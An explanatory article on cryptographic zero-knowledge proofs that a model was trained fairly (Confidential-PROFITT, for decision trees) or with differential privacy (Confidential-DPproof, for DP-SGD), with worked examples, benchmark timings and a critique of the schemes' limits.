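# CleverHans Lab's cryptographic proofs of fair and private model training

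## Before 2023: claims about training that outsiders could not check

Confidential-PROFITT and Confidential-DPproof are cryptographic systems that let a company prove how it trained a machine-learning model while keeping the model and the training data secret. Confidential-PROFITT, from 2023, lets an outside auditor confirm that a company built a decision tree (a model that sorts cases through a chain of simple questions) under agreed limits on discrimination. Confidential-DPproof, from 2024, lets the auditor confirm that the company trained with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the outcome of training.

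Ali Shahin Shamsabadi led both projects, first from the Alan Turing Institute in London and later from Brave Software, which makes the Brave browser. Xiao Wang's cryptography group at Northwestern University took part in both, and Nicolas Papernot is a senior author on both papers. Papernot heads the CleverHans Lab, which works on the security and privacy of machine learning, at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues) presented the fairness system at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) presented the privacy system there a year later.

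### Testing the finished model

Before 2023, outsiders could not check a lender's claims about a model it had trained to approve or refuse loans. The lender might say that the model treated women and men alike, and that it had trained the model privately, so that nobody could recover a borrower's file from the model.

The obvious way to check a model for fairness is to send it a batch of applications and compare the approval rates of the two groups, but the result depends on who is in the batch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model approves 70 percent of salaried applicants of either sex, but 60 percent of self-employed men and 40 percent of self-employed women. An auditor whose batch has 5 percent self-employed applicants in each group would correctly calculate a gap of one percentage point between the sexes. Another auditor, testing the same model with a batch in which half of each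 group is self-employed, would correctly calculate a gap of ten points.

An auditor who distrusts the test sample can ask for the model's parameters, the training records, and perhaps everything needed to run the training again. The lender refuses, with some reason, because the records belong to its borrowers and the model is a trade secret. Shamsabadi and colleagues gave these two problems, sensitivity to the test sample and loss of confidentiality, as their reasons for looking beyond tests of finished models. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, surveyed a related problem, in which many parties train on data they do not share. They also rejected full re-execution, because sending all the inputs and repeating all the computation takes too much communication and computing power.

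The privacy claim is even harder to test, because an auditor can only attack the model and see what leaks, and a failed attack rules out little beyond that attack. A lender's false claim may be deliberate or an honest mistake. Shamsabadi (2024), in *Brave Research and academic collaborators design a new framework*, pointed out that a firm may deliberately weaken its privacy safeguards to get a more accurate model, or may have an unnoticed bug in its training code.

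So there is a case for checking the training instead of the trained model. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Pioneering new approaches to verifying the fairness of AI models* (2023), an auditor with a certificate issued at the training stage no longer depends on a test set that may look nothing like the training data. This is a real gain, but it mostly shifts the sampling problem rather than removing it, because the guarantee is about the data the lender trained on, and the lender chose that data.

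### Verifiable claims and training logs

Researchers called for such checks before anyone had built them for fairness or private training. In April 2020, 59 researchers from companies, universities and policy institutes published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020). One of them, Adrian Weller, later co-authored both Confidential papers. The group observed that dozens of AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. They asked developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. One of their examples is a user who wants to check how much privacy a translation service gives to sensitive documents.

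The main institutional remedy Brundage and colleagues proposed was third-party auditing, similar to financial auditing. An independent auditor would get privileged, secured access to a company's private information and report whether the company's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate. The auditor would have to both report honestly and keep that information secret. Brundage and colleagues noted that they used "verify" loosely, without the mathematical certainty the word carries in computer science.

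Papernot's lab tried something more technical the following year. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted a way for a party to show that it had really done the work of training a given model. They had in mind disputes over stolen models, and owners who farm out training to workers they do not trust. Their scheme leans on how neural networks train. The trainer starts from random parameters, takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on that batch grows fastest), moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats. In symbols, step *i* is

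W<sub>i</sub> = W<sub>i−1</sub> − η · g<sub>i−1</sub>

where W stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the length of the step.

In proof-of-learning, the trainer logs which examples went into each batch and what the parameters were at various points during training. A verifier reruns some stretches of the log and compares the results, allowing for small differences caused by hardware. Rerunning more stretches makes the verifier more confident but takes more computation. An honest trainer produces the log as a by-product of training, with almost no extra work. A thief who has only the final parameters would have to work backwards to invent a plausible log that ends with them, which Jia and colleagues argued takes at least as much effort as training.

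Even if this works as intended, it falls short of what the lender needs. To rerun a training step, the verifier needs the batch of examples used in it, and those are the borrowers' files. A valid log also shows only that the lender did the training, not whether the training was fair or private. Later work, some of it from the lab itself, such as *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), found that dishonest trainers could get past the check. Shamsabadi and colleagues concluded from such results that verifying training requires cryptography. The failure of one non-cryptographic scheme does not quite establish that, but it makes their decision not to pursue another understandable.

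### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

From here on, the *prover* is the company or institution that trains the model and wants to prove something about it, and the *auditor* is the outside party that checks. (Cryptographers usually say "verifier".)

The prover starts with a commitment, a message that fixes a hidden value. Once the lender has sent the auditor a commitment to its training data, it can no longer change the data without detection, and the auditor cannot read the data from the message. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write the general form as

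com = Commit(m; ρ)

where m is the hidden value and ρ is a fresh random number. The commitment is *hiding* if com gives away nothing about m. It is *binding* if nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different values. The random number matters for hiding. Without it, an auditor who suspected that a certain field held either "approved" or "refused" could compute the commitment to each word and see which one matched.

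Commitments also address a fraud that testing cannot detect, in which a company shows the auditor one model and uses another. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that uses a model to decide claims. If the insurer has published a commitment to the audited model, it can prove to customers, without revealing the model, that the same model made each later decision.

The other ingredient is a zero-knowledge proof, which a survey by Scholl, Baum and colleagues defines as a protocol by which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Both sides know the statement, while the evidence that makes it true, called the *witness*, stays private. In the lender's case, the statement would be roughly: "the data behind this commitment, put through the training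 procedure we agreed on, gives the model behind that commitment." The witness consists of the data, the model and any random numbers used in training. The prover and auditor write the agreed procedure as a circuit, a fixed list of elementary operations such as additions and multiplications, and the proof shows that the prover carried out every operation correctly on the committed inputs.

Such a protocol needs *completeness*, which means that a lender that followed the procedure and runs the protocol honestly will convince an honest auditor. It also needs *soundness*, which protects the auditor. A lender that departed from the procedure cannot get the false statement accepted, however it behaves, except with a tiny probability. *Zero knowledge* protects the lender, since the auditor learns that the statement is true and nothing more about the data or the model. Shamsabadi and colleagues promise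 this even against an auditor who breaks the protocol's rules to try to learn more.

Soundness covers only the statement being proved, so a sound proof does not establish where the data came from unless the agreed circuit checks it.

### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

How can an auditor check a computation on numbers it never sees? In Confidential-DPproof the answer is a device that cryptographers call an authenticated value. The auditor picks one secret number Δ at random and keeps it for the whole session. For every hidden number x, the prover holds x itself along with a random tag M, and the auditor holds a key K, such that

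K = M − xΔ.

A preliminary protocol called vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE) distributes the tags and keys without revealing Δ or K to the prover, or x or M to the auditor.

For example, suppose Δ = 17 and all arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The prover wants to add two hidden numbers, 5 and 3.

| | Prover holds x | Prover holds M | Auditor holds K |
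|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 5 | 40 | 56 |
| Second number | 3 | 90 | 39 |
| Sum | 8 | 29 | 95 |

In the top row, 40 − 5 × 17 = −45, which is 56 modulo 101. In the next, 90 − 3 × 17 = 39. To add the numbers, the prover adds its values (5 + 3 = 8) and its tags (40 + 90 = 130, which is 29 modulo 101). The auditor adds its keys (56 + 39 = 95) without any message from the prover. The sums follow the same rule, since 29 − 8 × 17 = −107, which is 95 modulo 101.

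The auditor can learn nothing about the hidden numbers from the keys. Its key of 56 fits x = 5 with the tag 40, but it also fits x = 6 with the tag 57, and every possible x has one such tag. Since the tag is random, the auditor has no reason to prefer one value of x over another.

Suppose the prover cheats by claiming that the sum is 9. The auditor holds K = 95 and will accept only a tag M for which M − 9 × 17 gives 95. That tag is 46, which is the honest tag plus Δ. The prover does not know Δ, so it has to guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. Real systems use far larger numbers, which make that chance negligible.

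An authenticated value is therefore both a commitment and a number that the two sides can keep calculating with. Multiplication is harder because when the auditor multiplies two keys, the result contains a term in Δ² and the simple rule no longer holds. The two sides therefore need an additional check for each product, and training a model involves a very large number of products. At the end of the circuit, the prover sends the tag of the final result, and the auditor checks it against its own key. If the prover altered a number or skipped an operation, the tag will almost certainly fail to match.

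### Why the proof convinces one auditor

The same arithmetic limits who can rely on the proof. If the lender, having satisfied its auditor, takes the record of the session to a newspaper, a reporter can confirm that the value 8, the tag 29, the key 95 and Δ = 17 fit together. But anyone who knows Δ and K can produce a fitting tag for any value, such as 46 for a sum of 9 or 63 for a sum of 10. The auditor could have made up the entire record alone or given Δ to the lender beforehand. The check is convincing only to someone who knows that Δ stayed secret from the prover, and only the auditor knows that.

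Cryptographers call this a designated-verifier proof. Everyone else gets a certificate recording that the auditor accepted a proof about a committed model or training run, and has to take the auditor's word for it. Brundage and colleagues had wanted governments and civil society to hold auditors to account, and that is still necessary with the cryptography, though there is less to oversee. Their auditor had to report honestly and also protect the company's secrets, whereas this one never receives them.

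Shamsabadi describes Confidential-DPproof as a way to prove private training to any interested party, such as a customer, a regulator or a government. This is correct as long as each party acts as auditor in its own session, with its own Δ, but a lender with a million borrowers is unlikely to offer each of them a session.

Most zero-knowledge systems aim for short proofs that anyone can verify, but generating them takes a long time and a lot of memory, as Weng (2024) noted in a doctoral thesis at Northwestern. Interactive protocols built on VOLE give up public verification so that they can handle much larger computations on the same machine. Baum, Braun and colleagues have since found a method for making protocols of this family publicly verifiable, described in *Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge and Post-Quantum Signatures From VOLE-in-the-Head*. Confidential-DPproof keeps the interactive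 form, with a single auditor who holds Δ.

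## 2023: proving that a decision tree was trained fairly

Confidential-PROFITT works on decision trees, which are common in healthcare and finance. For example, a loan application enters a tree at the top. Each node tests one condition, such as whether the applicant earns more than $40,000, and sends the application left or right. The application ends at a leaf, which holds the decision.

A learning algorithm builds the tree from past loans whose outcomes, or *labels*, the lender knows. It starts with all the records at the top node, tries many questions, keeps the one that best separates the people who repaid from those who defaulted, and then does the same on each side. The usual score for a question is its *information gain*. For a question A at a node that holds the records X, the gain about some fact V is

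G<sub>V</sub>(A) = H<sub>V</sub>(X) − Σ<sub>a</sub> (|X<sub>a</sub>| / |X|) · H<sub>V</sub>(X<sub>a</sub>)

where X<sub>a</sub> is the set of records that give answer a. H<sub>V</sub> is the entropy, −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p over the possible values of V. It measures in bits how uncertain one would be about V for a record picked at random: 1 bit if the records are split half and half, 0 if they are all alike. An ordinary learner takes V to be the label. A fair learner also computes the gain about a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race.

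### Two meanings of fair

Shamsabadi and colleagues built the system for two definitions of fairness. *Demographic parity* asks for equal rates of positive decisions across groups, so a tree's parity gap is

gap = | share of men approved − share of women approved |.

*Equalized odds* takes the label into account. It requires the tree to approve men and women at the same rate among those who repay (the true positive rate) and among those who default (the false positive rate).

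Demographic parity and equalized odds can conflict. Suppose 60 percent of male applicants and 40 percent of female applicants would repay. A tree that approved exactly those people would satisfy equalized odds but have a demographic parity gap of 0.20. The lender and the auditor have to agree on a definition before the proof starts, because cryptography cannot determine which one is right for lending. Equalized odds also depends on the quality of the labels, and a lender normally learns whether someone repays only if it lent to them.

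### A limit on every split

Deleting the column for sex does not make a tree fair, because other features carry much of the same information. Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018), in *Fair Forests*, made this point when they proposed a fair learner of their own. Confidential-PROFITT's learner keeps the column and uses it to screen the questions. At each node it looks for the question A that solves

maximise G<sub>label</sub>(A) subject to G<sub>sex</sub>(A) ≤ γ

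where γ is a limit on how much any one split may reveal about the sensitive attribute.

Take a node with 50 men and 50 women, with invented numbers, and suppose that going left means approval.

| | Men sent left | Women sent left | Gain about sex | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 40 | 10 | 0.28 bits | 0.60 |
| Question 2 | 28 | 22 | 0.01 bits | 0.12 |

Before the split, the entropy of sex is 1 bit. Question 1 puts 50 people on each side in an 80:20 mix, which has an entropy of 0.72, so the gain is 0.28. Question 2 produces a 56:44 mix on each side, which has an entropy of 0.99, so the gain is 0.01. A limit of 0.05 on the gain rules out question 1, however well it predicts repayment, but allows question 2.

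Many tree learners use *Gini impurity* instead of entropy. It equals 1 − Σ p², the chance that two records drawn at random (with replacement) differ. The gains are then 0.18 and 0.007, and a limit of 0.05 gives the same verdicts. Gini impurity also needs no logarithms, so it is easier to use in a proof built from additions and multiplications.

For equalized odds, a learner can apply the same idea within each label by computing the gain about sex separately for those who repaid and those who defaulted.

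Similar rules already existed. According to *Exploring the Design Space of Fair Tree Learning Algorithms* (Stempel, Cerrato and Kramer, 2025), Kamiran and colleagues introduced the first discrimination-aware trees in 2010, combining the gains about the label and the sensitive attribute into one score. Raff and colleagues, who believed they were the first, subtracted one gain from the other. Castelnovo and colleagues published a version with a fixed threshold in 2022.

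The fixed threshold is much more convenient for a proof than the subtraction, because an auditor can check the fairness of each chosen split on its own. With subtraction, as Raff and colleagues acknowledged, a split that reveals a lot about sex can still be chosen if it predicts the label well enough. The auditor would then have to see the rejected splits to know whether the lender had followed the rule.

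### What the lender proves

The lender trains the tree privately, without cryptography. It then commits to the training records and the finished tree, and the two sides run an interactive, VOLE-based zero-knowledge proof. According to Xing and colleagues, the proof establishes that every committed path through the tree is correct, that the two groups pass through the tree in balance, and that the gain about the sensitive attribute at each node is below the limit.

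A path is correct if, at every node, the record's hidden value leads to the next node on the path. Without this check, a lender could falsely record a few women as going left instead of right until the tree appeared fair. Once the paths are fixed, the gain at a node depends only on how many men and women arrive there and how many of each go left. Those counts are sums over the paths, which take little computation on hidden numbers. The auditor learns whether each node is within the limit, but not which test is applied there or how many people reached it.

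The number of men and women the tree approves overall can be counted from the same paths. I think the reason for the proof to include the intermediate nodes, in most cases, is that differences in how those nodes treat men and women can cancel out in the overall counts.

A tree could favour men among salaried applicants and women among the self-employed, and still produce equal totals for men and women. The check at each node catches this because both biased splits reveal a lot about an applicant's sex.

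The lender also saves a lot of work by proving facts about the finished tree instead of replaying the training. *Fair Forests* used a version of the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records, with 45,222 people and 14 features. If a learner tries ten cut-offs for each feature, it considers 140 questions at a node. A proof that replayed one full level of the tree would have to cover about 6.3 million answers, compared with 45,222 if it covered only the questions the learner chose. Each answer involves a comparison between hidden numbers, which Xing and colleagues single out as taking a lot of computation to express in arithmetic.

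Because of this shortcut, these checks do not show that the lender picked the most predictive question at each node, or even that it used the fair learning algorithm. Any tree that meets the limits on the committed records would pass. An auditor who cares only about fairness loses little, but one who wants evidence that the lender followed a particular training procedure needs a different proof. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Xu and colleagues (2026) built one for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees. It lets the owner prove that it trained the model correctly on a committed dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that such proofs are hard because training is a long, often random computation, far larger than a single prediction.

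### Random forests and shared coins

Shamsabadi and colleagues extended the system to ensembles, in which many trees vote. In a random forest, the learner trains each tree on a random sample of the records, so the trees make different mistakes. A lender that chose the randomness itself could keep drawing samples until it found some that suited it.

Confidential-PROFITT therefore has the lender and the auditor flip coins together before training. In the standard protocol, the lender commits to a random string of bits, say 1011, and the auditor replies with its own, say 0110. The result has a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 elsewhere, which gives 1101. The lender cannot steer the result because it committed to its string before seeing the auditor's. If the lender never opens its commitment, the auditor does not learn the result, but the lender can still prove that it used the result.

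### Speed and accuracy

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the system on four public datasets, used to predict whether defendants will reoffend (COMPAS), local crime rates (Communities and Crime), missed credit-card payments (Default Credit), and whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult). They found that limiting the gain at each node made the final tree less unfair, and that a company could certify its tree to an auditor in less than two minutes. This held for both demographic parity and equalized odds.

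A lender could repeat a two-minute proof whenever it retrains its model. By comparison, Xing and colleagues report that Fairness-as-a-Service, a system that checks fairness from encrypted data, took more than 15 hours on 3,166 records and assumed an honest server. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

Stempel and colleagues tested how much this kind of limit on every split reduces accuracy, using COMPAS, Adult and a Dutch census dataset. They trained trees at 50 values of γ between 0 and 0.2, and repeated the experiment on 15 random divisions of each dataset into training and test records. For each tree they measured the parity gap and the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They summarised the trade-off between the two as an area, where 0.5 would be perfect.

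| Area under the trade-off curve | Adult | COMPAS | Dutch census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each split | 0.448 | 0.400 | 0.459 |
| Gains combined in one score | 0.451 | 0.402 | 0.464 |
| Limit with backtracking | 0.220 | 0.430 | 0.455 |

The fixed limit performs almost as well as a combined score, so Confidential-PROFITT's choice of a rule that is easy to prove looks reasonable. But the limit gives coarse control, since the 50 values of γ produced only about eight distinct trade-offs each on Adult and COMPAS, and three on the Dutch data. An auditor who tightens the limit slightly may see no change or a sudden drop in accuracy.

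The last row of the table covers backtracking, which addresses a weakness of building trees greedily, one node at a time. The ordinary learner makes a leaf when the best question breaks the limit or no question meets it. With backtracking, the learner returns to earlier nodes and tries other questions there. This did significantly better on COMPAS but badly on Adult, where the search was so slow that Stempel and colleagues could test only some of the settings within their ten-hour limit. A lender with enough time could use backtracking with Confidential-PROFITT's style of proof, since the checks apply to the finished tree however the lender found it.

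### From fair splits to a fair tree

Shamsabadi and colleagues say their certificate shows that the learning algorithm is fair "and hence, as a consequence, so too is the trained model". The inference from a fair algorithm to a fair model rests on their experiments, because small biases that each pass the check can add up along the tree's branches.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and γ, the limit on each split's gain about sex, is 0.05. The first question sends 63 men and 37 women left, towards approval, with a gain of 0.049. The gap between the approval rates of men and women is then 0.26, the largest that a single permitted split can produce here. A second question on the left side refuses 3 of the women, and another on the right side approves 3 of the men. Each has a gain of 0.044. Every node is within the limit, but the tree approves 66 men and 34 women, a gap of 0.32.

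There is a ceiling on this, at least if the learner measures gain by entropy. The information about sex in the leaves equals the sum of the gains at all the nodes, each weighted by the share of records that reach it. Each level of the tree can therefore add at most γ, and a tree with d levels at most dγ. For two groups of equal size, a standard inequality turns this into a limit on the parity gap:

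gap ≤ √(2 ln 2 · d · γ).

With γ = 0.05, the ceiling on the parity gap is 0.26 for a one-level tree and 0.53 for a four-level tree. To guarantee a gap below 0.10 in a four-level tree, the lender would need a γ of about 0.0018, which might leave it very few useful questions. Limiting γ at each node therefore does limit the gap for the whole tree, but too loosely to replace measuring the gap directly. A lender and auditor who want a particular parity gap would do better to have the proof also cover the overall approval counts, which it could compute from the same paths.

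Enforcing a limit on the whole tree's gap during training is harder than checking it afterwards, because whether the left branch is acceptable depends on the right branch. The learner can no longer work on them separately. Local limits are appealing partly because they avoid this problem. *Enhancing Group Fairness in Online Settings Using Oblique Decision Forests* (2023), by other researchers, also uses local limits, applying fairness constraints to the decisions at individual nodes in trees that learn from a stream of data.

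All these figures, including the ceiling, describe only the training records. Future applicants may differ from them, and a leaf that only a few people reached is weak evidence about those who will reach it later. The later project *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* is motivated by this weakness of certificates tied to a fixed dataset.

### Whose records?

A more serious difficulty is that the lender supplies the records, and committing to them does not make them genuine.

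A dishonest lender could shuffle the column for sex before committing, so that each record carries the sex of some other borrower. In the shuffled data, the answers to any question are almost unrelated to sex, apart from chance patterns at nodes with few records. Nearly every split therefore passes, and the learner can choose the questions it would have chosen with no fairness rule. The lender can then truthfully prove that every path is correct and every node is within the limit, even though the tree may discriminate against real applicants as much as an ordinary one.

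The proof is still useful to an auditor who has another reason to trust the records, or who mainly worries about honest mistakes in training. It offers little protection against a lender willing to falsify its data, and Luck and colleagues class Confidential-PROFITT among the schemes with no resilience to forged data. In 2023, the Alan Turing Institute reported that the team was already developing similar certificates for collecting training data and deploying models.

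## 2024: proving that a model was trained with differential privacy

Confidential-PROFITT saves work by checking a finished tree, regardless of how the lender arrived at it. A proof of private training has to cover the training itself, because the finished model can't show whether training was private. Private training adds random noise to protect the borrowers, but a run without noise could by chance end with the same parameters as a run with it. Shamsabadi and colleagues built a proof that covers training in Confidential-DPproof and released the code as open source.

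### What differential privacy promises

A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

An outcome can be anything that depends on the trained model, such as whether it refuses a certain applicant. Shamsabadi and colleagues let D′ be D with one record replaced by another. The two datasets are then the same size, so the lender can reveal the size without weakening the guarantee.

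Their best-known result has ε = 0.55. Suppose training would have a 10 percent chance of producing a model that refuses Ana's neighbour if some other record replaced Ana's. With Ana's record, the chance is at most e<sup>0.55</sup> (about 1.73) times as high, or 17.3 percent, plus δ, which was 0.00001 in the experiments. An attacker who knows that the dataset contains either Ana's record or one particular alternative, and considers the two equally likely, can guess which it is correctly at most about 63 percent of the time. At ε = 8 that limit rises above 99.9 percent, so the guarantee is very weak. The guarantee limits the effect of any one person's record, so the model can still learn that self-employed borrowers default more often.

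### Clipping and noise

The standard way to get this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes the ordinary training loop, in which each step follows the gradient of a small batch of examples. One step of DP-SGD works like this.

1. Pick a batch of about l examples at random.
2. Compute the gradient g<sub>i</sub> separately for each example.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C / ‖g<sub>i</sub>‖).
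4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by l.
5. Move the parameters a short way against the result.

For their main experiment, Shamsabadi and colleagues set C to 0.1 and σ to 3. A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.06, 0.08). The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in any direction, three times the most that one example can contribute. But 1,024 examples whose gradients all point the same way can together contribute up to 102.4, so the model still learns what they have in common.

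Each training step leaks a little about the records it used. Privacy accounting adds up this leakage over the whole run and computes ε from the noise level, the share of records in each batch and the number of steps. Choosing batches at random lowers ε because an attacker does not know which steps used a given record.

### Why attacks give only a lower limit

Without a proof, an auditor can test a privacy claim by attacking the model. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, describe the usual test as a game. A challenger trains with or without a target record, and an attacker looks at the result and guesses which. After many rounds, the attacker's error rates give a lower limit on ε:

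ε ≥ ln((1 − β − δ) / α)

where α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of misses. For example, an attacker who detects the record in 25 percent of the runs that used it, and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the others, shows that ε is at least ln 5, or about 1.6. (A careful auditor puts pessimistic estimates of both rates into the formula, to allow for luck.)

A better attack might have found more. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite an audit by Milad Nasr and others that reached ε = 1.6 for a model whose theoretical limit was 8. An auditor who gets 1.6 can't tell whether the model was trained correctly with ε = 8 or incorrectly with ε = 20. Stronger attacks narrow the gap, but they need the intermediate parameters or some of the training data, which the lender wants to keep secret. Some also need millions of training runs.

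### Committing to the data and the randomness

In Confidential-DPproof, the lender first publicly announces the ε and δ it intends to achieve. The lender and the auditor then agree on the training algorithm and all its settings, including C, σ, the batch size and the number of steps.

In the first phase, the lender commits to its training records using the authenticated values described earlier. The auditor learns the number of records, which it needs for the accounting, but not their contents.

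The second phase creates a *seed*, a short random string that a computer can expand into all the random numbers a training run needs. The seed determines the batches and the noise, so neither the lender nor the auditor should choose it alone. A lender that chose the seed could train with a thousand seeds and keep the most accurate model, or search for a seed that gives unusually small noise. An auditor who knew the seed could recompute the noise and subtract it, which would remove the borrowers' protection against that auditor. An auditor who chose the seed could also pick one that spoils the training and then blame the lender.

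So they make the seed together, in much the same way as the shared coins in Confidential-PROFITT. The lender commits to a random string k, and the auditor replies with its own random string r and a digital signature that covers both r and the commitment. The seed is

s = k XOR r

where XOR is the same bit-by-bit comparison as for the coins. Neither side can steer s, and the auditor never learns it. The signature lets the lender prove later, without revealing s, that it used the k it committed to and the r it received. A lender could still abandon a run it disliked and start again, but each new attempt needs a fresh r, so the auditor can count the attempts.

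### Proving every step

In the third phase, the lender proves that it ran all of DP-SGD correctly on the committed records with the agreed settings. One circuit covers how the records are shuffled into batches, each example's gradient, clipping, noise, parameter updates and the number of steps. If the lender skips clipping in even one step, the proof fails.

The noise takes some extra work, because stretching a seed gives numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, while DP-SGD needs numbers from a normal distribution. The lender converts them with the Box–Muller transform, a method from 1958 that turns two even random numbers u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> into two independent normal ones:

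z<sub>1</sub> = √(−2 ln u<sub>1</sub>) · cos(2πu<sub>2</sub>)

z<sub>2</sub> = √(−2 ln u<sub>1</sub>) · sin(2πu<sub>2</sub>)

With u<sub>1</sub> = 1/2 and u<sub>2</sub> = 1/6, the results are 0.59 and 1.02. Multiplying by σC = 0.3 gives noise of 0.18 and 0.31 for two coordinates of the gradient. Because the proof covers this calculation, the lender cannot substitute smaller numbers.

### Ninety-four hours for a simple model

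Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the system on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

| Dataset | Running time | Test accuracy | Certified ε | e<sup>ε</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 hours | 80% | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 hours | 88% | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 100 hours | 91% | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| MNIST | about 100 hours | 98% | 0.74 | 2.10 |

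More steps make the model more accurate, but they take longer to prove and leak more. The published timings show where the 100 hours go. On CIFAR-10, each image became a list of 4,096 features, and proving the gradient and clipping for one such example took 1.462 seconds. The full run had 225 steps with 1,024 examples each:

1.462 × 1,024 × 225 ≈ 337,000 seconds ≈ 94 hours.

Generating the noise took only 4.56 seconds per step, or 17 minutes in total. The MNIST run had just 55 steps, but with batches of 4,096 it processed almost as many examples, so it took about as long. These timings come from ARM machines rented from Amazon. The same calculation with the timings for Intel and AMD machines gives 136 and 191 hours.

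The model whose training took so long to prove is a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight for each class, adds up the weighted features and converts the totals into probabilities. For ten classes it has about 41,000 weights. The features came from a large neural network that was already trained on public, unlabelled photographs and stayed fixed throughout. The 91 percent accuracy therefore comes mostly from a network whose training the proof does not cover. This design is faster, and Shamsabadi and colleagues also cite earlier work by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, who found that under differential privacy, a simple model on good features beats a complex network trained from scratch.

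A lender may need less time than these experiments took. Logistic regression is a natural choice for loan records, and the time per example grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. With 64 features, each example took 0.021 seconds, so a run over the same number of examples would take about 80 minutes.

### Shuffled batches

The accounting behind these values of ε assumes *Poisson sampling*, in which every record has the same independent chance of entering each batch. Confidential-DPproof instead shuffles the records and splits them into batches of equal size. Shuffling is faster in ordinary training, and it is still preferred in many large-scale implementations, according to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026). But a record in the first batch cannot also be in the second, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*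 (2026) attributes the different privacy behaviour of the two methods to such dependencies.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked models trained with shuffling whose ε was calculated as if they had used Poisson sampling, and found up to four times the claimed leakage. The leakage depended heavily on the batch size. For a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1.0, they measured at least 3.46 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Confidential-DPproof used batches of 1,024 and 4,096, which is reassuring, although 0.96 is again a lower limit from one attack. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) also proved that there are substantial gaps between the two methods over several passes through the data.

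Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say that their protocol could support Poisson sampling with negligible overhead, by using the joint seed to flip a biased coin for each record. The coin flips would add little overhead, but the batches would then vary in size. With an average of 1,024 examples, the standard deviation would be about 32, so a circuit that hides the batch sizes would need room for perhaps 1,184 examples at every step. This would add roughly 15 hours to the CIFAR-10 run, which seems worthwhile for an ε that matches the training.

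They also extended the system to DP-FTRL, a private training method whose guarantee does not rely on random batches. On a toy dataset of 100 records, proving DP-FTRL training took about three times as long as proving DP-SGD training, and noise accounted for nearly all the extra time.

The shuffle in Confidential-DPproof has faults, but it is the one the auditor agreed to. Annamalai and colleagues also tested two sloppier kinds of shuffling, which they found in 2.6 percent of public code repositories for non-private training. One, which forms the batches before shuffling them, had a privacy loss of at least 1.00 where the claim was 0.1. A lender whose code did this by mistake could not complete the proof.

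### The accounting

The proof covers the training, and the auditor, who knows all the settings, can work out ε afterwards with a public formula. Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026) are therefore too harsh when they object, in their paper on VeriDP, a later system for proving private training, that this forces the auditor to trust the lender's claim about ε. They also list the lack of certified accounting among VeriDP's own limitations. Keeping the accounting separate has the advantage that a better formula can later give a tighter ε for a run the lender has already proved.

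The published ε of 0.55 looks doubtful because the formula behind it may not fit the paper's definition of privacy. For batches of 1,024 from 50,000 images, σ = 3 and 225 steps, the standard method gives an ε of about 0.54 for datasets that differ by one *added or removed* record. Shamsabadi and colleagues define privacy by *replacing* a record, which can change the sum of the clipped gradients by twice as much. Annamalai and colleagues note that this definition typically requires about twice the noise. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so its ε could be as high as 1.1, which would allow a factor of 3 instead of 1.73. A tighter calculation would give an ε between 0.55 and 1.1. An auditor can correct the figure with a few lines of code and no new proof.

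### One person, several records

DP-SGD clips each record separately, so its guarantee covers individual records rather than people. If a hospital trains on five records from the same patient, the ε for that patient is five times as large. An ε of 0.55 per record becomes 2.75 for the patient, and the factor e^ε rises from 1.73 to about 16. In an account of the system for Brave, Shamsabadi states that each client's protection depends on that client contributing only one data point. The hospital could merge each patient's records into one before training, but the auditor would need a way to know it had done so.

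The same problem arises with any other change to the data before the commitment. Suppose a lender adds a column showing the default rate on each borrower's street. On a street with two borrowers, each one's row now reveals something about the other. Clipping limits the influence of each row, but a single borrower's history now affects several rows. The lender could do this without bad intentions, and the proof would still verify.

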